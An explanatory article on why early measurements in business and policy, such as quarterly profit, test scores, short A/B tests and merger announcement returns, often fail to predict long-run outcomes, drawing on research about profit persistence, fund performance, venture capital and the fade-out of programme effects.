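# Long-run outcomes: why early success in business and policy may not predict later results

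## What is a long-run outcome, and why can it not be measured sooner?

A long-run outcome is the result that people ultimately want from a decision but can observe only after a long delay. Adult earnings are a long-run outcome of schooling, and survival is a long-run outcome of cancer treatment. Decision-makers usually have to act and learn using what they can measure within days or months. Economists, medical statisticians and engineers who run experiments at internet companies have all studied how much to rely on those early measurements, and their answers vary considerably by setting.

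Suppose a firm halves its customer-support staff in January. Its wage bill falls at once, few customers leave in the first weeks, and profit for the quarter rises. But the owners want higher profit over the next five years. Customers who waited an hour on the phone in February may decline to renew in November, or they may not mind the wait. The time between a decision and the measurement of its result is called the horizon. Here the horizon is three months for the quarterly profit and five years for the profit the owners care about.

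Even at three months, the cut may not have caused the rise in profit. A rival might have closed in the same quarter, for example. The owners need to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between the profit the firm made with the cut and the profit it would have made over the same months without it. That second, unobserved profit is the counterfactual. One way to estimate it is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares them. The firm could randomly assign half of its customers to the smaller support team and the rest to the old one. Because the assignment is random, the two halves should differ on average only in the support they receive, so the customers with the old team can stand in for the counterfactual.

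Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a similar experience. In 2024 it announced that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 support agents. Early figures looked good, with the time to resolve a query falling from 11 minutes to two and customer satisfaction holding steady. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the company had begun to recruit people again, with two freelance agents at that point, but still called itself "very much" an AI-first business. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* noted that his remark conflicted with the earlier figures, and suggested that those figures might have worsened since or that the harm might lie in other measures of customer experience.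 Siemiatkowski's remark is one executive's judgement, and nobody has published an estimate of the chatbot's effect on Klarna's long-run profit.

### Levels and effects

"Will it do well later?" can be a question about a level or about a treatment effect. An investor may want to know whether a firm that does well now will still do well in ten years. If Y is profit ten years from now, the investor wants the expected value of Y given what the firm earns today. This level depends on persistence, the degree to which performance in one period carries over to later periods. A manager may want to know whether an action that helps now will still help in ten years. That treatment effect is the expected value of Y with the action minus the expected value of Y without it.

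*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes decisions that depend on cause and effect from those that need only a forecast. A policymaker considering whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The paper applies this distinction to hip and knee replacements among patients of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that covers older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation makes sense only for patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint. Of the 98,090 patients in the sample, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Identifying those patients beforehand requires a good forecast of survival but no estimate of how surgery affects it, and the researchers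 excluded deaths in the first month to keep the effect of surgery out of the forecast.

Businesses mix up the two when they try to keep customers. They usually send discounts to the people most likely to leave. "Retention Futility", a paper by Ascarza that won an award from the American Marketing Association (2019), argues that firms should instead pick the customers whose behaviour an offer would change most. Suppose a discount lowers one customer's chance of leaving from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. The first customer is more likely to leave, but the discount reduces the second customer's chance of leaving by five times as much.

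Evidence about levels therefore does not settle a question about effects. If the most profitable firms in an industry stay on top for twenty years, an investor can use that to decide which shares to hold, but a manager cannot tell from it whether copying those firms' support policy would raise profit. Conversely, a training scheme might add the same amount to every participant's wages for decades while their ranking by income changes every year.

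### Why waiting takes as long as it does

Part of the delay in measuring a long-run outcome is the time people take to reach it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a policymaker who wants to choose class sizes based on pupils' later success at work, but has to decide when only test scores are available. More money can pay for more classrooms and better records, but the pupils will still take years to grow up. The paper also analyses a job-training experiment in California that yielded nine years of employment records, and measuring the nine-year effect directly meant waiting nine years. In cancer trials, most patients may survive the early months whichever drug they receive, so doctors look at tumour size as a surrogate (an early measure used in place of the long-run outcome).

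Even internet companies, which are unusually well equipped to measure outcomes, have this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, while the platforms track their business results by the quarter or the year. The participants agreed unanimously that ordinary tests could not run long enough to show those results. A longer test takes engineering time, keeps a better version of the product from some users while it runs, and competes for users with other tests, on platforms that may run 10,000 or more a year. A few companies do run single tests for more than a year, but only as exceptions.

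Long horizons also leave few results to learn from. A century of records contains a hundred one-year results but only ten separate ten-year results. An analyst can start a new ten-year window every January and count 91 of them, but each window shares nine of its ten years with the next, so the extra windows add little information. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives an exact example. If investment returns are random and independent of one another, and an analyst repeatedly averages the latest 36, each average correlates with the one before it at 35/36, or about 0.97, because they share 35 returns. A fund's three-year record, plotted month by month, will therefore form a smooth line that looks like steady skill, and the line would look much the same if the returns were random.

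### How noise turns into years

Luck makes the shortage of results worse, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a firm's true advantage over its rivals is m percentage points of return a year, and that luck moves the return in any one year with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swings) of s points. Over n independent years, luck moves the average by only s/√n, the standard error. By a common convention, an average counts as different from zero once it lies at least two standard errors away. Setting m equal to 2s/√n and solving for n gives the number of years an observer needs:

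n = (2s/m)²

An advantage of 2 points a year is large enough to make a firm's owners rich, but if yearly noise is 8 points, it would take (2 × 8 / 2)², or 64, years to distinguish it from no advantage.

Because of the square, small changes in the inputs greatly change the time required. Detecting an advantage of 4 points takes 16 years, and detecting an advantage of 1 point takes 256. The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because after 64 years the expected average lies exactly on the two-standard-error line, and bad luck will leave the observed average below it about half the time. An 80 percent chance of clearing the line requires about 129 years.

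Real investment funds give similar figures. The adviser IFA, which recommends index funds and so has an interest in the result, looked at funds that had survived for 20 years and beaten their benchmarks. Their average advantage was 1.04 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 6.44, for which the formula gives 153 years of data. Readers may question how IFA picked its funds, but the arithmetic is right. After 20 years, the average winner's advantage was only about 0.7 standard errors above zero.

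Outcomes can also become noisier over longer periods. Dean Eckles of MIT, in an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gave the example of a clinical trial that counts deaths from any cause over five years. Patients face many risks, so much of the variation in who dies may have nothing to do with the drug. *Doing More with Less* found a related difficulty in marketing. A firm that chooses which customers to target by modelling long-run results directly may not improve those results, even if they are what it cares about, particularly when the result is the sum of many repeated actions, such as purchases.

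The calculation so far assumes that years are independent, but business years often are not, because a popular product or a long boom can lift several in a row. If each year's luck has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous year's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further year, the 64 years become about 119. At a correlation of 0.5, they become 192. The multiplier is (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the correlation. If bad years tend to follow good ones, r is negative and the wait gets shorter. The calculation also assumes that m stays the same throughout, which is a very strong assumption for any firm over 64 years.

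*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a theoretical work on testing investment strategies against past data, accounts for dependence between periods by using an effective sample size, which is the number of independent periods that would carry as much information as the periods on record. It adds that long booms and slumps do little harm to the estimate if the strategy's advantage is the same in both. But if the advantage exists only in booms, each boom provides roughly one new observation of it, however many months the boom lasts.

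In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) treated chance as a process in which a firm's percentile rank next year depends on its rank this year, with probabilities that never change. Using data on US companies from 1965 to 2008, they calculated how long a firm had to perform at a high level before this process stopped being a plausible explanation. Because the process can produce long winning runs without special talent, it is a harder test than a series of coin flips. It also allows for regression to the mean, the tendency of less extreme results to follow extreme ones.

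### More units, same horizon

Observing many units at once reduces noise, but it does not reveal later effects any sooner. One year of data on 64 firms with the same 2-point advantage and independent luck gives the same standard error as 64 years of data on one firm. Similarly, an online test with millions of users can detect a tiny change in behaviour within a week. Doubling the number of users would make the estimate of the one-week effect more precise, but it would not measure the five-year effect. If a policy starts to produce benefits or do damage in its tenth year, observing more firms will not reveal it any earlier.

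The units' luck must also be independent. Firms that follow the same strategy tend to suffer the same shocks. If a quarter of the yearly variance is common to all of them, the standard error cannot fall below 4 points however many firms join the sample, and 4 points is twice the advantage being looked for. A randomised comparison largely avoids this problem, because a recession hits both groups and cancels out of the difference between them. But it needs two groups, and a firm or a country that acts once, as a whole, supplies only one.

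In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, which is that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. If a ten-year-old spends the year on a new arithmetic course, the score that child would have got on the old course does not exist. Holland described a statistical solution, which is to estimate the average effect over many children, some on each course, instead of the effect on one child. His other solution, which he called scientific, is to assume enough stability that one unit can serve as its own comparison. For example, someone who flicks a light switch and concludes that it turned on the lamp assumes that the room behaves as it did a moment earlier.

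An observer can compare one unit at two times like this only if two conditions hold. The result under the old arrangement must not depend on when someone measures it, and going through one arrangement must not change how the unit responds to the other. A light switch meets both conditions. A firm that tries five years with a large support team and then five years with a small one meets neither, because the economy will have changed and the first period will have attracted some customers and driven others away. Both conditions become less believable as the horizon lengthens, so this method tends to be unavailable in the same cases where the statistical method is.

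In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Klarna Card Users Hit 6.5 Million But Stock Plunges on Lower Outlook* (2026) reported that Klarna's revenue was up 27% and its financing of big-ticket purchases up 82%, while its shares fell sharply on a lower forecast of transaction volume. Admirers of the chatbot can point to the revenue and critics to the shares, but neither figure separates the effect of customer support from that of new products or consumer spending. There is also no otherwise identical company that kept its staff to compare Klarna with.

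### Missing failures and a moving target

Even where many long records exist, they overrepresent successes, because failures tend to drop out of the data. Bankrupt firms stop filing accounts, and fund companies close or merge their worst funds. Survivorship bias is the error of judging only by the cases that remain. The economist Merton Miller, quoted in an article on Warren Buffett in the statistics magazine Significance, observed that if 10,000 people try to pick winning stocks, someone will score a great coup by chance alone. If each person had an even chance of beating the market each year, about ten would beat it ten years in a row. If those ten wrote books on investing, a reader who had never heard of the other 9,990 would have no basis for discounting their advice.

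IFA's *How Long Is Long Enough* examined 120 strategies at the fund company T. Rowe Price, including closed ones, and found that 61.7% had either underperformed or failed to survive. Only four of the 120 (3.3%) passed a test that pure luck passes 2.5% of the time, and luck alone would have produced three. IFA has a commercial interest in this result too, but leaving out the closed funds could only have made T. Rowe Price look better.

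Experiments have their own survivorship problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large in either direction. Teams are especially quick to stop a test that is obviously doing harm. This is sensible, but it means platforms know much less about how harmful changes develop over time than about how beneficial ones do. Platforms also tend to reserve their holdouts (groups of users who stay on the old version for months or years) for the changes with the most impact, so their long-run evidence comes from an unusual set of cases.

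The thing under study also changes during a long test. Engineers keep refining a new feature, and a ranking algorithm that learns from its users' data will drift even if no engineer touches it, so the final result reflects a sequence of versions. The users change as well. New people join over time, and a short test includes mainly those who visit often. Patterns that a company found in old experiments on notifications can go out of date as the notifications change.

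Suppose Klarna had randomly assigned half of its customers to the chatbot in 2024 and kept the experiment running for five years. In 2029, it would have a good estimate of how the 2024 chatbot affected people who were customers in 2024. If engineers had kept updating the chatbot, the estimate would instead reflect the effect of five years of successive versions, most of which no company would install by then.

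## How well does early business success predict later success?

A firm that earns high profits this year will usually earn above-average profits next year. Fast profit growth predicts future growth much less reliably. A firm whose earnings have grown faster than the typical firm's for three years is about as likely as any other to do so for the next three. Neither finding shows what caused the success.

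### Growth in earnings

Investors pay high prices for companies that have grown quickly because they assume the growth will continue. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) tested that assumption on US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 of them in an average year. A single exceptional year can raise a five-year average, so they counted five-year runs, in which a company's growth beat the median company's every year. Half of all companies beat the median in any one year, so if each year's growth were unrelated to the last, (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, would have a five-year run.

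| Share of surviving companies that beat the median every year | For 5 years | For 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Growth in operating income | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Growth in earnings | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected from chance alone | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Long runs of sales growth are clearly more common than chance would produce, but the difference is smaller for operating income and disappears for earnings. This is probably because a company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices or opening new shops, which lowers its profit margins.

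Companies with a record of above-median earnings growth were no more likely to continue it than chance would suggest. In an average year, 222 companies had beaten the median in each of the previous three years and went on to survive the next three. Of these, 28 (12.5%) also beat the median in each of the next three years, which matches the (1/2)³ expected by chance. For sales, the figure was 22.8%. Technology and drug companies did slightly better than chance on earnings (4.1% had five-year runs), but the difference was only four companies out of 331. Survivorship bias probably inflates all these figures, because a company has to survive the whole period to complete a run, while the median also includes companies that later disappear.

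Professional analysts predicted growth only a little better than companies' past records did. Chan and colleagues used analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth from 1982 onwards to sort companies into fifths. In the top fifth, the median forecast was 22.4% a year, and median growth over the next five years was 9.5%. In the bottom fifth, the forecast was 6% and the result 2%. The analysts ranked the two groups correctly but predicted a gap of 16.4 points, when the actual gap was 7.5. Much of that actual gap could have been predicted from dividends, because companies that pay small dividends keep more money to invest and so tend to grow faster per share. Dividend yields in the two groups differed by 5.9 points. The forecasts were much closer to actual growth in the first year, which was 18.3% in the top fifth and 5.1% in the bottom.

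Share prices did little to predict growth either. The 10% of companies whose earnings grew fastest over five years had started out slightly cheap, with a book value (the net worth shown in the accounts) equal to 88% of their market value, against an average of 69% for the others. Five years later the fast growers' ratio had fallen to 56%, because investors had bid up their shares after the growth happened.

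### Levels of profit

High profitability can persist even when profits don't grow. A company that earns 20% on its assets every year while its rivals earn 10% has a large and lasting advantage, but its profits won't grow if it never adds assets.

Textbook economics predicts that such an advantage will disappear, because high profits attract competitors. To measure how fast, economists mostly use a method that Mueller developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, applied a version of it to fifty years of data. Let π(t) be the percentage by which a firm's profit rate in year t exceeds the median for the whole economy. The simplest form of the model is

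π(t) = α + λπ(t − 1) + luck.

Here λ is the fraction of last year's deviation that carries over into this year. If luck no longer affected a firm, its π would settle at α/(1 − λ), where it stays the same from year to year. The model therefore splits an early lead into a permanent part and a temporary part that shrinks to λ times its previous size each year.

Among 85 large US manufacturers that survived from 1950 to 1999, λ, the share of a temporary lead that remains after one year, averaged 0.34. At that rate, 12% of the lead remains after two years and 4% after three. Mueller's 1986 estimate for the United States was 0.49, which leaves 12% after three years. Gschwandtner interprets the difference as a sign that competition strengthened after 1970. Average estimates for other countries range from close to zero to about 0.5.

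The permanent part was large. Gschwandtner divided the survivors into thirds by their profits in the first three years. The top third began 47% above the norm, and the model projected that it would settle at 35% above. The bottom third began 30% below the norm, and its projected level was 14% below. By these estimates, an early leader loses about a quarter of its lead within a few years and keeps the rest.

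Gschwandtner also followed 72 firms that were among the 500 largest in 1950 but had left the market by 1999, and their results differed from the survivors'. The top third fell from 45% above the norm to 9% above. The bottom third, which started 37% below, never recovered. Nobody in 1950 could know which firms would last until 1999, so a forecast based only on survivors is too optimistic about the leaders.

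The method also works only for firms whose profits tend to return to some fixed level, and about 40% of the survivors' profit records failed a test for this. A lucky year may have had lasting effects in some of those firms, while others may have had too little data for the test to detect a return.

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, dispute the idea that some differences in profitability between companies are permanent. They studied 5,266 US companies from nearly all industries between 1980 and 2012. Only 498 were in the sample throughout, but they held 72% of the assets. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that all these survivors were equally profitable in the long run, with a typical return on assets of about 9.5% a year. Shorter-lived companies still differed from one another in profitability more than twenty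 years after entering the sample.

The two studies used different industries, periods and definitions of profit, which may account for some of the conflict. Thirty-three years is also a short record for a noisy series, so real differences of a point or two between survivors could easily go undetected. A finding that survivors are equally profitable after three decades is little help to an investor choosing between young firms today, since the differences between those firms may last longer than the investment.

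Averages can also hide a few exceptional companies. Workplace Insight's *What we have wrong about why some companies are more successful than others* (2019) reported a study by Phebo Wibbens of the business school INSEAD. Earlier work had found that success typically lasted about five years. Wibbens found that companies with "higher-order" resources can keep a competitive advantage more than three times as long as previously believed. These resources are distinct from the assets and skills that affect profit directly.

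### Regression to the mean

Part of the fading of early leads needs no competition to explain it. Suppose that each firm's result in a year is the sum of a lasting component u, which differs between firms, and fresh luck Z. A firm with an outstanding result probably has a high u, but it probably had good luck as well, and the luck will not carry over. If results are equally spread out in both periods, and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

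expected later deviation = r × early deviation,

where r is the correlation between the two periods.

Suppose the average return on assets in an industry is 10% and r is 0.5. A firm that earned 22% this year was 12 points above average, so the best forecast for next year is 6 points above average, or 16%. A firm that lost 2% was 12 points below average, so its forecast is a return of 4%. The overall spread of returns stays the same because new luck will push other firms out to the extremes.

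In this model, r is the share of the variation between firms that comes from lasting differences, var(u)/(var(u) + var(Z)). If lasting differences and luck contribute equally, r is 0.5. If luck contributes three times as much as lasting differences, r is 0.25 and the expected later result for the 22% firm is only 13%.

A correlation between one year and the next is not enough to predict results ten years out. If the firm's advantage is permanent and only the luck changes, the forecast for the 22% firm is 16% next year and still 16% in year ten. If half of any advantage disappears every year, the forecasts are 16%, 13%, 11.5% and so on, and almost none of the advantage remains after ten years. Both patterns produce r = 0.5 over one year. Predicting a ten-year result requires the ten-year correlation, or a model such as Mueller's that estimates the permanent and temporary parts of profitability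 separately.

Regression to the mean also makes ineffective actions look effective. Boards tend to replace chief executives after bad years. In the example, a firm that lost 2% should expect to improve by 6 points whoever is in charge, and the new executive will probably get the credit. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* makes the general point that an action managers take only when performance is unusually low will tend to precede an improvement, even if the action has no effect.

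### How chance produces star firms

Luck alone can make a firm look like a star, just as it can an investor. Of 1,000 equally able firms whose results each year depend only on luck, about 31 would beat the median five years running. A researcher might find that many of the 31 hold short meetings or promote from within, but about half of them would still fall below the median in the sixth year. In Chan and colleagues' data on earnings growth, 57 companies had such five-year runs, close to the 59 predicted by chance.

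With a looser definition of success, the number of firms that qualify by luck depends heavily on how long the records are. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post about an early version of Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed's work, reports that they looked closely at 865 firms with at least 11 years of data, 45 of which ranked in the top tenth five or more times. If ranks were independent from year to year, luck would put only two or three firms in this group if every firm had exactly 11 years of data, but 37 if every firm had 20 years.

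A company's performance rank in one year is not independent of its rank the year before, which makes lucky streaks longer. Henderson and colleagues allowed for this in their 2012 study and still found more sustained top performers than chance would produce, both by return on assets and by Tobin's q (a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets). So some firms probably do have something that others lack. But chance alone also produced enough sustained top performers to fool many observers, and the researchers concluded that anyone who wants to study great companies needs a very demanding standard for picking them.

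Even the surplus of real stars may not reflect superior ability. According to *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, Henderson and colleagues also proposed a model in which all firms start out equal and have the same expected changes, but some change position less often than others. The model fits the data on persistence well. If it is right, a company that stays at the top for fifteen years may have got there by luck and stayed because its position rarely changes.

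Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, used a model to show that chance alone can produce large and persistent differences in profit between firms that began identical. Each firm's costs follow a random walk, in which each period's luck adds to all the luck before it. Costs might behave this way if a lucky discovery lowers them permanently. The firms compete in a Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price.

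If two firms start with equal costs and their relative costs then follow a random walk, the most likely single result is that one firm leads the whole time. Over ten periods, the probability of this is about 35%, compared with 0.2% for ten independent coin flips all landing the same way. The least likely result is that each firm leads for five periods, which has a probability of about 6%.

The leader in Denrell's model has lower costs than its rivals, so an investor would be right to expect its lead to continue. But a rival that copied the leader's management style would gain nothing, because that style did not produce the low costs.

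Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the very best performers may not be the ablest on average. Suppose that ability varies between firms with a standard deviation of 1. Half the firms work in stable markets, where luck also has a standard deviation of 1, and half in volatile markets, where it has a standard deviation of 5. A firm that performs 2 points above average could easily come from a stable market, and its expected ability is about 0.6. A firm 5 points above average almost certainly comes from a volatile market, where results depend mostly on luck, and its expected ability is only about 0.2. A firm would have to perform about 16 points above average for its expected ability to reach 0.6 again.

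The argument requires that observers cannot see how much luck affects each firm's results. In this example, if they know which market a firm is in, better results always indicate higher expected ability. In practice, observers often know something about the market, as when they compare an oil explorer with a water company, but rarely enough to remove the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related oddity in a simple model of repeated selection, where the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

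### Venture capital and patents

Early success predicts later success better in venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2017) summarises past research that put the correlation between the returns of a venture capital firm's successive funds at close to 0.7. By the formula above, if one fund beat the average by 10 points, the firm's next fund would be expected to beat the average by nearly 7. Mutual funds, which buy shares on the stock market, show almost no persistence in performance.

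Nanda and colleagues studied individual investments that US venture capital firms made between 1961 and 2006. They counted an investment as a success if the company later sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). About 15% of the investments met this standard. Each additional IPO among a firm's first five investments was associated with an IPO rate about 13% higher, in relative terms, across its next 50. That means a rise from 15% to roughly 17%, or about one more IPO in 50 investments.

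About half of this persistence came from firms continuing to invest in the same regions, industries and stages of a company's life. To test whether skill explained the rest, the researchers looked at how other venture capital firms' investments had done in the same state, industry and year. Those results strongly predicted a firm's early success, which suggests that early success came largely from where and when the firm invested. They then predicted later success using only the part of early success that other firms' results explained. This should remove any effect of the firm's own skill, but the persistence was as large as before. Early winners also showed no talent for choosing promising sectors later.

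Early success seems to give investors better access to deals. Founders cannot easily tell which investor would help them most, so they go by reputation. Investment firms whose early investments went public later made fewer investments in the risky first round, joined larger groups of investors and became more central in the industry. Adjusting for these changes removed between half and three-quarters of the persistence in success that investing habits had left unexplained. Better access to deals would also explain the contrast with mutual funds, since anyone can buy a listed share and a fund with a good reputation pays the same price as everyone else.

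Early luck can be mistaken for skill, but it can also cause later success. A client choosing a venture capital firm therefore has good reason to prefer one with early wins, even if its partners are no cleverer than their rivals. But the advantage fades with experience, as firms that started well and firms that started badly both tended to move towards the industry average.

Firms with highly valuable early patents were much more likely than other firms to have highly valuable patents later. In *Citations or dollars?*, Xu, Mariani and colleagues (2021) followed 7,440 firms that held US patents, and compared each firm's most valuable patent from its first five years of patenting with its most valuable one from later years. They estimated a patent's economic value from the movement of the firm's share price just after the patent office granted it. Of the firms in the top 5% on early value, 51.6%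 were also in the top 5% later, about ten times the rate expected by chance. Almost half of the later top group had not been in the early one. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, was one of these firms, while Amazon was in the early top group but not the later one.

To separate ability from the advantages of early success, Xu and colleagues matched firms in the same industry that had similar numbers of early patents and similar citation counts but different early economic value. The firms with higher early value later scored 60% higher on economic value. They also produced more patents, which gave them more chances to produce a valuable one. Among pairs that also matched on later patent numbers, the gap was 35%. Xu and colleagues conclude that early value partly reflects a lasting ability to do valuable research.

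The measure of economic value is based on share-price movements, so it tends to favour patents from large companies. A 1% rise in the share price adds $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion but $10 million to one worth $1 billion. Large companies usually stay large, and the matching did not include market value, so some of the apparent persistence in research success may be persistence in size. Citations avoid this problem, and they showed less persistence. Firms in the early top 5% by citations were 5.1 times likelier than others to be in the top 5% later, compared with 21.9 times for economic value.

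### Share prices as an early measure

A share price is in principle a forecast of a company's whole future, which traders with money at stake constantly revise. If these forecasts were reliable, people could judge a decision by how the price moved on the day it was announced, instead of waiting years.

Researchers who study mergers have relied heavily on this idea. They take the change in the buyer's share price over a few days around the announcement, subtract the change that the overall market's movement would predict, and treat the remainder as the value investors expect the deal to create. *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) found that 92% of the articles in three leading finance journals that measured value creation in mergers had used this figure.

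Across more than 47,000 acquisition announcements by US companies from 1980 to 2018, the share-price reaction had no meaningful correlation with two later outcomes. The first was whether the buyer wrote down the goodwill from the deal within five years. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the target's identifiable assets, and writing it down is an admission that the target is worth less than it cost. The second was the buyer's return on assets over the following years, compared with its industry and its own past. The share-price reaction did correlate with whether the companies completed the deal, but only slightly.

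A basic statistical model predicted the deals' outcomes reasonably well from facts that were public on the day of the announcement, such as the relative size of the deal and whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. Ben-David and colleagues ranked buyers by the predicted success of their deals and compared their share returns over the next five years. The gap between the top and bottom 30% was 8 to 11 percentage points when they ranked buyers using the model, but less than 3 when they used the share-price reaction to the announcement.

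The change in a buyer's share price when a merger is announced is a flawed measure of the deal's value, because investors also learn about the buyer from the announcement. A company may make an acquisition because its own research has failed or because it has spotted a threat, and investors revalue the whole company accordingly. Ben-David's 2026 summary of the research, *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, gives the example of Microsoft's purchase of the security firm CyberX for $160 million. Microsoft's shares rose by 2.25%, which added $33.5 billion to its value. If that rise measured only the value of the deal, CyberX was worth about 200 times what Microsoft paid for it. Across the full sample, the dollar reaction varied 6 to 13 times more with the size of the buyer than with the size of the deal.

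This evidence weakens the case for using announcement-day prices to measure a treatment effect. The companies may still have been priced correctly, because $33.5 billion could have been a fair revision of Microsoft's total value. But the model's success with public facts suggests that investors were also overlooking something about the deals.

In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012) studied close contests in which two or more companies bid for the same target. They used the loser to estimate how the winner would have done without the merger, since the bidders' share returns had moved closely together before the contest. Over the three years after it, the winners underperformed the losers by 50%. The market's reaction to the merger announcement had not reflected this gap.

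## How well do early policy results predict later ones?

Much of the evidence from business is about how well firms perform over time, such as whether a profitable firm stays profitable. Policy research has more evidence on how much a programme changes outcomes, because governments sometimes use a lottery to decide who gets a new programme, and researchers can then follow the winners and losers for years. The benefits of school programmes usually shrink within a year, while those of job training tend to grow over two or three. In a few well-known trials, an early benefit disappeared and came back, or turned into harm.

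Evidence on the effects of policies after ten or more years is scarce. Researchers affiliated with J-PAL, a network that tests anti-poverty programmes, have run more than a thousand randomised trials. According to J-PAL's *Long-run outcomes*, the vast majority of estimates from such trials cover only the first few months or years.

### Effects that fade

In 2008 the Ugandan government's Youth Opportunities Program offered cash to groups of poor young adults in the north who wanted to start a skilled trade, such as tailoring or carpentry. Each group wrote a proposal for training and tools. Successful groups received a lump sum that averaged $382 a member, about a year's income, and nobody checked how they spent it. More groups qualified than the budget could cover, so a lottery picked 265 of the 535. Researchers surveyed about five members of each group, 2,598 people in all.

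After four years, the grants had raised earnings by 38% and hours worked by 17%. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) found that these gains had disappeared after nine years. Recipients had stopped expanding their businesses, while people without grants had found ways to earn through small businesses and casual labour. Recipients still owned more durable goods and did more skilled work, but they no longer earned or consumed more than the others.

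The effect later seemed to return. Fiala, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis*, contacted the participants again in 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and found that the grant group's income was 22% higher. The table converts their estimates at the study's rate of 1,720 shillings to the dollar. Each range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

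| Years after the grant | Effect on monthly earnings | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $8.40 | $3.80 to $13.00 |
| 4 | $10.60 | $5.00 to $16.10 |
| 9 | $2.40 | −$7.30 to $12.10 |
| 12 | $7.00 | −$0.90 to $14.90 |

The nine-year estimate is close to zero, but its range includes the full four-year effect, so the earnings data alone cannot show that the benefit vanished. Consumption also converged, which strengthens the case for fade-out. However, Fiala and colleagues could not rule out that the nine-year and twelve-year effects were the same. A modest, steady benefit measured with a lot of noise could have produced both estimates.

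The twelve-year result is also weak by itself. If the grants no longer had any effect on income, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Income was one of three main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, and the other two, employment and food security, showed no overall effect. With three independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would look this strong about 22% of the time. The income gain came entirely from men, although women had gained as much as men at four years. The effective follow-up rate was 83%, which is good after twelve years, but a very cautious correction for the missing people weakens the result further.

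*Timing matters* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, emphasises that the date of a follow-up can change its conclusion, particularly around a shock such as a lockdown. A trained carpenter may have little advantage over a casual labourer in a growing economy, but a larger one when casual work is scarce. If so, the nine-year and twelve-year results could both be correct for the years they cover.

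Education has far more trials to draw on. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) combined 87 randomised trials of programmes for children up to the age of 14, including reading lessons, preschool and efforts to prevent drug use. It compared each effect at the end of the programme with the effect on the same measure later. The average effect began at 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. It fell to 0.21 after six to twelve months and to 0.07 after one to two years. Later averages were around 0.10, but this small rise is poor evidence that benefits came back, because few trials lasted that long and those that did had started with larger effects.

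For the first six to twelve months, their results give a simple forecast:

later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × initial effect

A programme that raised scores by 0.30 standard deviations should later show an effect of about 0.20, and one that raised them by 0.60 should show about 0.34. Programmes with no measured effect at the end have an average later effect of 0.06, which might come from skills that the test missed. This 0.06 also makes small effects look durable, since an initial effect of 0.15 should shrink only to 0.13. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the initial effect as a reasonable best guess of the effect one year later.

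Watts and colleagues also tried to predict which programmes would have lasting effects. Educators have proposed many explanations for why effects last, such as longer programmes, extra hours of teaching or the involvement of parents. Only two of the twelve features tested made a statistically significant difference. Effects lasted better in programmes for older children than in preschool programmes, and better in programmes that targeted one area of development than in broader ones. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and after one to two years the preschool effects seemed to last better instead. Of the 199 effects that began above 0.20 standard deviations, only 37 (19%) had not shrunk after a year, and they could see no pattern among the 37.

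Some of this shrinkage might be regression to the mean. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out*, tested a range of explanations using 677 effect sizes from 42 studies of school programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind. They concluded that measurement and estimation problems accounted for only a small part of fade-out. The pupils kept improving after the programme ended, so they had not forgotten what they learned, but they improved more slowly than the control group.

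Many researchers prefer to call fade-out "catch-up", and regard it as good news for the children who missed the programme. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time* argues that this is misleading, because the control group shows what would have happened to the treated children without the programme. If the control group can count to 100 by the age of seven, the treated children would have learned to do so by then anyway. The programme taught them sooner, which may be worth something, but it did not change what they could eventually do.

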